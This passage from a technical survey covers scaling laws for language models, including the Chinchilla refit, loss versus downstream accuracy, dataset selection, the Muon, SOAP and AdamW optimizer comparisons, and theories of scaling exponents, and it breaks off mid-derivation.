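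The two papers weigh the causes of the error differently, partly because they explain different numbers. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.88 and lowered it to 0.73 by correcting for batch size. Porian and colleagues start near the uncorrected figure, so they have a larger gap to explain. Both papers found that learning-rate decay had little effect on the split. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still attributes the error to measuring models early in training, before they had converged.

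### An error in the second sweep

Chinchilla's sweep contained a mistake too. Its third method gave a lower exponent than the other two, with an oddly narrow confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. Without the original data, they recovered 240 runs from a published chart by reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, then refitted the formula.

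| Constant | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for parameters, a | 0.454 | 0.513 |

The original team confirmed the cause. Their fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the total so small that the program stopped searching too early. The paper had also rounded β to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. With the refitted constants, the best model for Gopher's compute budget has 72 billion parameters and is trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly matching the model the team had built using its other two methods.

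The two sets of constants look very different, but they predict nearly the same loss in the middle of the data. For 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the original gives a loss of 2.531 and the refit gives 2.530. The predictions diverge as they are extrapolated further. At Chinchilla's size they are 1.921 and 1.974, and the loss floors are 0.12 apart. A good fit to the measured runs therefore does not show that the individual constants are right.

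In the earlier example with 100 times more compute, the refit predicts a loss of 2.131 for the model with 10 billion parameters and 2.154 for the one with 29 billion, the size given by the older rule. The better split could have reached 2.154 with about a third less compute.

### What developers did with the rule

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes the training loss for a given amount of training computation. It doesn't account for the computation needed to run the model afterwards, which is lower for a smaller model. By the refitted formula, a model with 35 billion parameters could match the predicted loss of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion, if it trained on 3.6 trillion tokens instead of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. Training would take about 30% more computation, but each use of the model would take half as much.

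Developers have gone much further than that. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), OLMo-7B was trained on 17.5 times as much text as Chinchilla's ratio recommends, and Llama 3 70B on more than 10 times as much. The formula is still useful for such decisions because it estimates how much higher the loss will be if a developer chooses a smaller model.

Developers also began using scaling laws to forecast individual training runs. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI said that it had predicted the model's final loss on internal company code by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the prediction shortly after training began, without using results from the run, and the measured loss closely matched it. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or training compute in the report, so outsiders could not repeat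 the calculation.

### How much tuning small models need

Sweeps with smaller models take less compute, but several researchers have found that laws fitted to models below about 100 million parameters are unreliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute this to poor tuning. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. At each size they drew hyperparameters at random from wide ranges, such as 0.00001 to 0.1 for the learning rate, and kept the best result.

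With 4 random configurations per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. The number of configurations mattered most. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. This is consistent with Pearce and Song, since formulas that use different counts can all predict the loss well but imply different splits of the budget. Letting the learning rate decay barely affects the split, but it matters for predicting the loss, since it cut the squared error on the largest model by 98%.

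Small models need so much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, and at 134 million, 28.1% did. Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of including such a configuration at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. Even that standard is loose, because if a token averages four characters, 0.1 bits per character is about 0.3 nats per token, several times the benefit Shazeer measured for gated units. Lourie and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions in hyperparameter space affect the loss near the best setting, and this number dropped to about one as the models grew.

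These results come from one modern transformer design and one dataset, but they fit what Porian and colleagues found. In both cases, giving all model sizes the same light tuning hurts the small models most and so produces the wrong curve.

### Extrapolated floors and the pre-norm case

Long extrapolations are risky even with good tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart beyond it, because the estimates of the floor varied widely. Small models' losses are far above the floor, so they give little information about where it is. But at a large enough scale, the other two terms almost disappear, and the predicted loss depends almost entirely on the estimate of the floor.

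This affected comparisons of two places to put normalization in a transformer. The original 2017 design, called post-norm, normalizes after adding a block's output to its input. Pre-norm normalizes the block's input instead. An influential 2019 experimental study favoured pre-norm in most settings but post-norm for translation between languages with plenty of data. Most researchers considered the matter settled in 2020, when a theoretical analysis showed that pre-norm gives better gradients at the start of training.

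Lourie and colleagues tried to recover that answer from small models alone. They trained pre-norm models with 128 configurations at each of three sizes (4, 34 and 134 million parameters), and post-norm models with about 500 at the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. If model size and data grow together, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 at 4 million. The whole comparison used about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs.

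Pre-norm scaled better over the tested sizes. Predictions for larger sizes depended on whether the two designs were assumed to share a floor. With a shared floor, pre-norm stayed ahead, but with separate floors, the fitted curves crossed and post-norm eventually did better.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that pre-norm has a loss floor of 1.90 and an excess loss of 0.60, that post-norm has a floor of 1.80 and an excess of 0.75, and that both excesses halve with every tenfold increase in compute. Pre-norm starts with the lower loss, 2.50 compared with 2.55, but after one tenfold increase it has the higher loss, 2.20 compared with 2.18. If both floors were 1.85, the same starting losses would mean excesses of 0.65 and 0.70, and the curves would never cross.

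The data could not show which assumption was right. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it did better where the laws were most reliable, and because post-norm was harder to tune at every size. Their choice is consistent with the failure of HybridNorm, which also places some normalization after the block. But they knew the accepted answer before they started. A comparison with an unknown outcome would test the method better, especially because the method left room for judgment about which evidence to trust.

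### Whether loss stands for capability

All these laws predict loss, but people use language models to answer questions and write code. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do, and said that researchers needed to check whether lower loss improves results on real tasks.

The best evidence that loss predicts downstream performance comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which plotted loss on general text against loss on test questions for more than 6,000 checkpoints. Models trained on the same data lay close to a single curve. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or replacing a transformer with Mamba, which processes text very differently, had only a small effect, and changing the model size or optimizer settings had almost none. The paper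 concludes that two models trained on the same data to a similar loss will perform about equally well on downstream tasks.

However, they measured performance by the loss on the correct answer, not by accuracy. A model can assign the right answer a higher probability than before and still rank a wrong one above it. One of their Mamba models never beat chance on a set of hard science questions, even though its loss on the correct answers fell smoothly along the curve.

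The ablations by Zhao and colleagues, which measured the accuracy of models trained on the same data, are harder to reconcile with this conclusion. AttnRes raised the loss by 13% but lowered accuracy by only 6 points, while Sigmoid Attention raised the loss by 2.4% and lowered accuracy by 16 points. If loss determined accuracy, Sigmoid Attention should have been much more accurate than AttnRes. Part of its drop in accuracy may come from the shorter test questions, but the loss did not reveal that problem either.

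The results may differ because the two groups tested different kinds of designs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared architectures that many developers already use, and a design with a serious hidden weakness would be unlikely to become so popular. Zhao and colleagues tested newer changes, some of which alter how attention selects information. Both failures also had a higher loss than the baseline, so loss correctly showed that they were worse. But it badly understated the damage from Sigmoid Attention, and an engineer might have accepted a 2.4% increase in loss to get a faster model. Lourie and colleagues recommend evaluating a few tasks as a check. When they did this for pre-norm and post-norm, both designs followed the same trend of accuracy against loss.

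Predicting a score that no model has yet reached is harder. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 (39%), performance improved smoothly enough to extrapolate. On the other 28, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much or showed no trend. The proportion depends on the tasks and on the range of models. For example, results on the question-answering test BoolQ showed no visible trend in one set of models, because their losses were too similar, but showed one in a set with a wider range of losses.

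Models with equal loss could have equal capability even if few tasks are predictable. All models trained on the same data might follow the same curve relating loss to performance on some task, but if that curve bends, researchers cannot tell where from the small models on its early part. An engineer choosing between two architectures may need only the loss, but someone who wants to know whether the next model will pass a particular test needs to know the shape of the curve.

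### Choosing training data with small models

Loss is a poor guide for comparing training datasets, because each dataset makes a different kind of text easy to predict. In the 2025 paper, Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on held-out text from C4, both sets of models followed the same curve relating loss to performance on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. When they measured loss on program code instead, the C4 models seemed to do much better on HellaSwag at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the held-out text reversed which collection looked better.

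A more direct method is to train small models on each dataset and compare their scores on the tasks themselves. *DataDecide* (2025), by Ian Magnusson and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere, tested this method by training models of up to 1 billion parameters on 25 datasets. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better with a small model also did better with the largest. Rankings at 150 million parameters were right for about 80% of pairs, compared with half for random guessing. They also tried eight methods that fitted scaling laws to several model sizes, but none gave better decisions for the same amount of computation than ranking the datasets at one size.

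In small models, the probability assigned to the correct answer was a more useful measure than accuracy. Accuracy on hard tests is close to chance at that size, so it barely separates the datasets. The probability changes more smoothly, and using it made some tests more than 80% predictable with only 0.01% of the target models' compute. However, the target models had only 1 billion parameters, so the result does not show whether the same rankings would hold for a model a hundred times larger.

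## Comparing optimizers: how a speedup shrank and returned

As with datasets, the optimizer that does best on small models may not do best on large ones. Developers have trained most language models with AdamW, and researchers have proposed many replacements that they claimed were 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Later studies of billion-parameter models measured speedups ranging from 1.4 times to almost none, depending partly on how each team chose the hyperparameters.

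These studies usually measure speedup like the compute-equivalent gain used for ablations, but in training tokens:

speedup = tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss / tokens the new optimizer needs to reach it

Researchers fit a curve to several AdamW runs and read off how much data AdamW would have needed to match the other optimizer's loss. The resulting speedup ratio is very sensitive to small errors in loss, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues calculate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in computation. If AdamW is slightly undertuned, the other optimizer can therefore look much faster than it is.

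### What matrix-based optimizers do

AdamW adjusts the step for each weight using only that weight's own past gradients. But a layer's weights form a matrix W, and so do their gradients, G. Matrix-based optimizers use the relationships between the entries. The simplest of them is Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in a 2024 blog post. It averages recent gradients into a momentum matrix M, then changes the weights:

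M ← βM + (1 − β)G

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηs·UVᵀ, where M = UΣVᵀ

Here β sets how much of the old average to keep, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and s is a constant that depends on the shape of the matrix. The last equation is the singular value decomposition, which splits M into separate directions. U and V hold the directions, and Σ holds the strength of M along each one, called a singular value. By leaving out Σ, Muon sets every singular value to 1.

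Suppose M has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The table compares three updates, with Adam's averaging turned off so that its update is the sign of each entry.

| Optimizer | Rows of the update | Strength along (1, 1) | Strength along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Adam without averaging | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

In this example Adam loses the weaker direction entirely, while Muon gives both directions equal weight.

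An exact decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ by repeated matrix multiplication. It scales M down, then repeats a calculation that turns each singular value x into ax + bx³ + cx⁵. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315 for the first eight rounds. With these coefficients, a singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two, then stays between about 0.7 and 1.1.

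Shampoo, an older method, keeps running averages L of GGᵀ and R of GᵀG, where G is the gradient. L measures how the rows of G vary together, and R does the same for the columns. The update is L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4). Without the averaging, this equals Muon's update, UVᵀ. SOAP uses Shampoo's averages to rotate the gradient into coordinates that vary nearly independently, applies Adam in those coordinates, and rotates the result back.

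SOAP needs a lot of memory because it has to store these extra matrices. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports that, for a model with 760 million parameters, SOAP needed 4.5 times as much optimizer memory as AdamW and each step took 2.3 times as long. Muon needed half as much optimizer memory as AdamW, and its steps took 15% longer.

### Tuning AdamW properly

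In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that many claimed speedups came from weak baselines. Several papers had compared new optimizers with AdamW at settings taken from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, a speedup as large as most of those claimed for the new optimizers.

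They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 8 times Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. For each optimizer they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no change helped. The best settings differed widely between optimizers. AdamW worked best with a weight decay of about 0.1, and Lion with about 0.6. They compared only finished runs, because the ranking could change while the learning rate came down.

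No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. Muon, SOAP and a third matrix-based method, Kron, were about 1.3 times as fast on models with up to 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedups of Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1. Muon's average score on downstream tasks at that size was 66.98, compared with 67.15 for AdamW. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW.

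The evidence at 1.2 billion parameters is weaker than the evidence from smaller models, because a full search at that size took too much compute to repeat for every optimizer. Wen, Hall and colleagues instead fitted formulas to the best settings of the smaller models and extrapolated them. For AdamW, they checked the extrapolated settings against a full search, which improved the loss by less than 0.003, but they do not report a similar check for Muon. After the first round of searches, they had also retuned only the learning rate for Muon, but the learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size for AdamW, because the other settings had seemed to matter little as the models grew.

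Using the same settings for two versions of an optimizer can also exaggerate the difference between them. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, tested a version of Muon that weakens the weight decay as the learning rate falls. With shared settings on a very small model, it appeared 1.52 times as fast as ordinary Muon. After both were tuned, it was 1.03 times as fast. The small remaining improvement in loss grew by about 40% as the models became eight times larger. However, the largest model had only 15 million active parameters, and the two larger sizes had one run per setting.

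### A scaling rule that preserved the speedup

Qiu and colleagues proposed that the speedup had disappeared because Muon's settings were wrong for larger models. They used muP, the theory of how settings should change with width, to derive learning-rate rules for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo.

Unlike Adam's update, Muon's has singular values that all equal 1, so it cannot lengthen a vector. If the n inputs to a layer each have a size of about 1, the outputs change by at most about the learning rate, however large n is. Muon can therefore use the same learning rate for hidden layers of any width, whereas Adam's has to fall as 1/n.

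Weight decay also needs a different adjustment. Qiu and colleagues found by experiment that the fraction of each weight that decay removes per step, ηλ, should fall as 1/width when the amount of data grows with the model. With AdamW, η already falls as 1/width, so λ can stay fixed, but with Muon η stays the same, so an engineer has to lower λ.

They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters, then used these rules to set the hyperparameters of models with up to 1.4 billion. Model width tripled over this range. The table shows how different rules affected the settings of Muon's hidden layers and its speedup over AdamW.

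| Rule | Learning rate | Share of weights removed per step | Speedup at 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same settings at every size | unchanged | unchanged | much lower than at 190 million |
| Both fall as 1/width, as for AdamW | one third | one third | below 1.1 |
| muP, with decay falling as 1/width | unchanged | one third | about 1.4 |

The speedups of SOAP and Shampoo also stayed close to 1.4 under the muP rules. To check whether the rules had put AdamW at a disadvantage, Qiu and colleagues doubled and halved the learning rate and weight decay used for the larger models. None of these changes improved any of the four optimizers.

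This shows that a poor scaling rule can make a real speedup disappear, but not that this happened in the earlier study. Wen, Hall and colleagues used fitted formulas, not either of the failed rules in the table. They also trained for up to eight times as long relative to model size, with batches at least three times larger. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that these differences make the studies hard to reconcile, and argue that their own small batches probably understate the benefit of matrix-based optimizers.

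Their experiment also shows how a measurement can depend on theory. The losses at 1.4 billion parameters are empirical results, but the conclusion depends on the rule for setting the learning rate, which came from an analysis of infinitely wide networks. An experimenter who cannot tune the largest model directly needs some such rule, and even keeping the small model's settings assumes that the best values do not change with size. The theory was also incomplete. Under muP, weight decay should remove the same share of each weight at every width, but experiments showed that a smaller share worked better in wider models.

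### Fixing the size of the weights

Some of the researchers who had reported the shrinking speedup proposed a more direct remedy. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Hyperball, which replaces weight decay in the main weight matrices and works with any optimizer.

It relies on the fact that modern transformers normalize their layers, so multiplying a whole weight matrix by a constant often hardly affects the output. What matters is the matrix's direction when all its entries are treated as one long vector. Let R be the length of this vector and U the length of the optimizer's update before the learning rate multiplies it. If the updates are random and there is no momentum, each step adds about η²U² to the squared length, while weight decay removes about 2ηλR². These balance when

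R = U·√(η/2λ)

Each step then turns the weights by an angle of about ηU/R, or √(2ηλ), in line with Kosson and colleagues' result for AdamW. Weight decay therefore mainly controls how fast the weights change direction. As this predicts, two AdamW runs, one with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2 and the other with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1, had nearly identical loss curves, and the weight matrices were about twice as large in the second run.

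Hyperball sets the speed of turning directly instead of relying on this balance. It keeps R at its initial value and gives every update the same length before projecting the weights back to length R:

W ← R·N(W − ηR·N(u))

Here u is the update from Muon or another optimizer, and N divides a matrix by its length. On models with 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, while Muon with weight decay was about 1.1 times as fast. The advantage of Muon with Hyperball grew with longer training. With Hyperball, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 across widths and depths, compared with 2 to 4 for the versions with weight decay.

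Other results were less clear. In a run with 8 billion parameters and 159 billion tokens, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but the researchers had chosen the hyperparameters for both runs by hand, so some of the gap could come from tuning, as in the earlier papers. On a public benchmark with a fixed model, Hyperball only lowered Muon's average loss after 3,325 steps from 3.2790 to 3.2782.

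Keeping the length exactly constant may also be stricter than necessary. In *MuonGS*, Glentis, Li and Hong (2026) removed only the part of each update that points along the current weights, which lets the weights grow slowly. In longer runs on models with 160 and 400 million parameters, they estimated a further speedup of up to 15% over Muon with Hyperball.

### Larger models and other measures of success

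NVIDIA's researchers tested these optimizers at a much larger scale in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026). Their models were mixtures of experts, which contain many feed-forward blocks but use only a few of them for each token. They trained one model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, on 3 trillion tokens. At the same batch size, Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW. The model trained with Muon averaged 82.5 on math tests, compared with 79.7 for the one trained with AdamW, and the two were level on coding.

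The largest model had 72 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens. Muon again had the lower loss and scored 4.5 points higher on coding, but 3.3 points lower on math. However, the Muon run also used batches twice as large and, unlike the AdamW run, increased the batch size gradually at the start. Instead of tuning the learning rate separately for each optimizer, Khona and colleagues scaled Muon's updates so that the typical change in a weight matched AdamW's. Qiu and colleagues had argued that this rule is wrong across models of different widths. The experiments are good evidence that Muon still works well at this scale, but they do not establish how large its speedup is.

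SOAP had a problem that was hard to see in small models. To save time, its standard code updated the rotation only once every several steps and left out the newest gradient. With very large batches, this caused temporary loss spikes in a 621-million-parameter model and made an 8-billion-parameter model diverge. Updating the rotation at every step, with the newest gradient included, fixed the problem.

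An optimizer that needs less data can still take longer to train a model. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every main comparison with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language models when the researchers measured training time. The standard Muon code took up more than half of that time. Wen, Hall and colleagues cite work in which better code reduced the extra computation to under 10%.

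A model with a lower pretraining loss also may not be better after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 30 to 600 million parameters and measured how well they learned a new task and how much they forgot. The models pretrained with Muon always had a lower loss before fine-tuning than those pretrained with AdamW. But with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models learned the new task with less forgetting. On a set of math questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for the smallest model and at 10 for the largest.

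Li and colleagues also found that Muon's advantage in pretraining loss shrank as models grew, even though they tuned both optimizers at each size. A constant speedup would produce the same pattern, so this result alone doesn't show that the speedup shrank. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that, at 40 tokens per parameter, using 1.4 times as much data lowers the loss by about 0.11 for a model with 30 million parameters and by 0.04 for one with 600 million.

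Many developers switched to Muon before researchers agreed on the size of the gain. In 2025, Wen, Hall and colleagues could name only one notable large model trained with a form of Muon, Kimi K2. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) reports that by October 2026 most of the leading open mixture-of-experts models used it for their weight matrices, including DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. DeepSeek's report cites "faster convergence and improved training stability", but the company still uses AdamW for the word embeddings and the output layer. NVIDIA, by contrast, trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with AdamW.

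## What counts as a test of a theory

An engineer can choose between AdamW and Muon by comparing the loss each reaches with the same compute, but the better result is poor evidence for a theory of why that optimizer reaches a lower loss. Batch normalization, for example, works well, but later experiments cast doubt on the original explanation for it. Researchers have proposed several standards for better evidence.

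### Predictions that could fail

In 2022, Blaas, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues organized *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They asked for papers that state a hypothesis about deep learning and refute it by experiment. They took their standard from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction. Predicting that test error will fall with more data carries almost no risk, but predicting that it will fall in proportion to the number of examples raised to the power −0.185 is risky because nearly every possible result would contradict it.

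Explaining a known result is a weak test of a theory. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd theory. For published examples of double descent and grokking (delayed generalization), it counts how many of the network's parameters are prime numbers after rounding. In both cases the count tracked test performance. Prime numbers presumably have nothing to do with generalization, but a network has so many measurable properties that anyone who already has the performance curve can search for one that matches it. Adjustable constants cause the same problem, because a formula with one free constant can usually match any single measurement exactly.

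Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypothesis and their plans for the experiment and analysis before seeing any results. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss was partly similar, but the company published it only after the result was known and based it on a fitted curve rather than a theory.

A correct prediction also gives little support to a theory if rival theories predict the same thing. At the 2022 workshop, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued for "severe" tests, which a model is likely to fail if, and only if, it is wrong in a way that matters. Researchers can create such a test by changing the supposed cause directly. They often attribute the success of ensembles, which combine several networks' predictions, to the diversity of those predictions. Taiga Abe reported at the workshop that encouraging diversity during training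 almost always made ensembles worse. Simran Kaur reported that changing the batch size and learning rate together could change a network's sharpness without affecting how well it generalized.

A theory should also hold outside the setting where its authors developed it. Comparing it with experiment requires an estimate of the error. Forde and Paganini (2019), in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, wrote that the field was missing hypothesis testing and the estimation of uncertainty. They distinguished statistical uncertainty from systematic uncertainty. Random seeds cause statistical uncertainty, which repeated runs reveal. Repeating runs would not reveal systematic uncertainty, such as that caused by the warmup in the 2020 scaling sweep, which was too long for small models.

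Later workshops turned these standards into competitions. In 2024, the Science of DL Workshop's Debunking Challenge offered $1,000 for the best challenge to a common belief. Entrants had to summarize the belief in terms its supporters would accept and explain how their results conflicted with it. The organizers' examples included Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment and the correction of the Chinchilla fit. The 2026 workshop, ICLR's Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning, also promoted controlled experiments that test theories, but the Science of DL Workshop's Challenge that year asked entrants to use scientific understanding to improve a model. Entrants only had to describe concretely how to get the improvement, which is a lower standard than an engineer would apply.

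### Can a theory predict a scaling exponent?

Scaling laws are a good test case for these standards because a theory of them has to predict a number, the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076 for parameter count, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. Engineers get exponents by fitting curves, but several theories try to derive them.

#### The dimension of the data

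A photograph has thousands of pixels, but most combinations of pixel values look like noise. If meaningful inputs vary in only d independent ways, they lie on a d-dimensional surface, called a manifold. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, supposed that a network with N parameters cuts this surface into about N cells and fits a simple function in each. The side s of a cell then shrinks as N^(−1/d). A ReLU network fits straight pieces, so its error on a smooth function is proportional to s², and the loss is proportional to the square of the error:

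L ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

With d = 8, the exponent is 0.5. Halving the side of the cells takes 256 times as many parameters and cuts the loss to a sixteenth.

To test the formula, they had to measure d separately, so they compared the distances from each input to its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer. On a d-dimensional surface, a fraction 2^(−d) of the points have a second-nearest neighbour at least twice as far away as the nearest. When d is 5, that is about 3% of the points.

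Sharma and Kaplan trained "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and the measured dimension was close to 4 divided by the exponent, as the theory predicted. In a more demanding test, they added the outputs of two teachers with dimensions of about 3 and 5. The combined data had a dimension of about 8, but a network that learns the two parts separately should have an exponent set only by the part with the larger dimension. The students' exponents matched this prediction.

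The formula did not match the exponent for language. The observed exponent of 0.076 corresponds to 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in GPT-2, which gives an exponent of 0.044 or less. The derivation gives 4/d only as a lower limit on the exponent, for functions with no special structure. The observed exponent satisfies that limit, but many others would too. GPT-2's first attention layer had 50 to 80 dimensions, which would have matched, but Sharma and Kaplan did not trust that layer as a measure of the relevant dimension. Replacing the 4 in the formula with 7 would also have produced a match, but the formula would then no longer have agreed with the results from the student networks.

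Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to the amount of data, replacing the cell size with the distance to the nearest training example. They found that the relationship held for students and teachers but was "less clear" on standard image datasets. They also predicted that once a dataset is far larger than a model of fixed size needs, the gap between the loss and its limit should shrink in proportion to 1/D, where D is the amount of data, whatever the architecture or dataset. For very wide networks, the gap should shrink in proportion to 1/width. Experiments on several standard networks and datasets agreed with both predictions. To their knowledge, they were the first to show the 1/D result for deep networks on realistic data. Both predictions apply only where more data or width would improve the loss little, so they are of limited use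 for planning a large run.

#### Skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from discrete skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. They assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most frequently used skills first, and that the kth skill is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α). Once the model has learned n skills, the total frequency of the rest is proportional to n^(−α), and so is the loss above its floor E. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N:

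L − E ∝ N^(−α)

If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the exponent for training steps is α/(1 + α).

They tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, each asking whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones have an odd sum. They set the subtask frequencies so that α was 0.4. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly, as the theory requires. But the exponent for training steps was 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, so ten times as much training cut the loss by about two-thirds rather than about half.

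*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which Michaud co-wrote, describes a rival "domino" model in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to training time. On this task, the domino model implies that the time to learn the kth skill is proportional to k, while the original theory implies k^1.4. Michaud and colleagues had already measured times that grew as about k^1.13, which is closer to the domino model. The domino model's exponent for training steps would be 0.40, which is also closer to the measured value than the original theory's. But because the measurements were made before the domino model was proposed, they are a weak test of it.

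Michaud and colleagues first measured a scaling exponent of 0.083 for parameters across six Pythia language models. Under their theory, the frequency of the kth most common skill should then be proportional to 1/k^1.083. To look for these skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and grouped those with similar gradients. The size of the kth largest group fell as 1/k^1.24, but the power was uncertain by at least 0.2, so any scaling exponent from 0.04 to 0.44 would have passed the test. On the artificial task, where the true power was 1.4, the same method gave about 1.1.

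The theory is also hard to refute on real text because it allows the loss on a token to fall either suddenly or gradually as models grow. For some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at a certain model size, but for most it fell gradually. Michaud and colleagues interpret the gradual declines as several skills contributing to the same token, though they acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory typically treats skills as independent. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, so frequency alone may not determine the order in which skills are learned.

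#### Features that share dimensions

A language model has to represent tens of thousands of tokens in a space with a few thousand dimensions. It can do this by giving them directions that partly overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that interference between these directions produces the scaling law. Two random directions in a model of width m, meaning m dimensions, have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If the loss comes from this interference, it should also be proportional to 1/m.

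Researchers trained a small network to compress a long list of features into m numbers and then reconstruct the list. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing the weight decay. With little superposition, the network ignored rare features and the exponent depended on how often each feature occurred, much as in the theory of skills. With strong superposition, the exponent stayed near 1 unless the frequencies were very uneven. The experiment changed the supposed cause directly, although in a network far simpler than a language model.

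Liu and colleagues then fitted four families of published language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and found that the loss fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. But the wider models in these families are usually deeper too, and the theory covers only width. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. Bahri and colleagues also derived an exponent of 1 for very wide networks from a different argument, so finding that exponent would not single out this theory.

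*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that the match does not identify the mechanism, and suggests testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes with width or feature statistics. Changing how often features occur would be especially informative, because the exponent should change if rare features go unlearned, as in the theory of skills, but stay near 1 under strong superposition.

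#### Exponents from the statistics of text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the exponent for data from two properties of text. The first is that the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). The second is that uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards a limit as n grows, and the gap to that limit shrinks as n^(−γ).

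In a sample of D tokens, random noise in the measured correlations has a size of about 1/√D. A model can detect a correlation at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than this, so the longest context it can use, n*, grows as D^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that context, its loss depends on the uncertainty that remains at n*:

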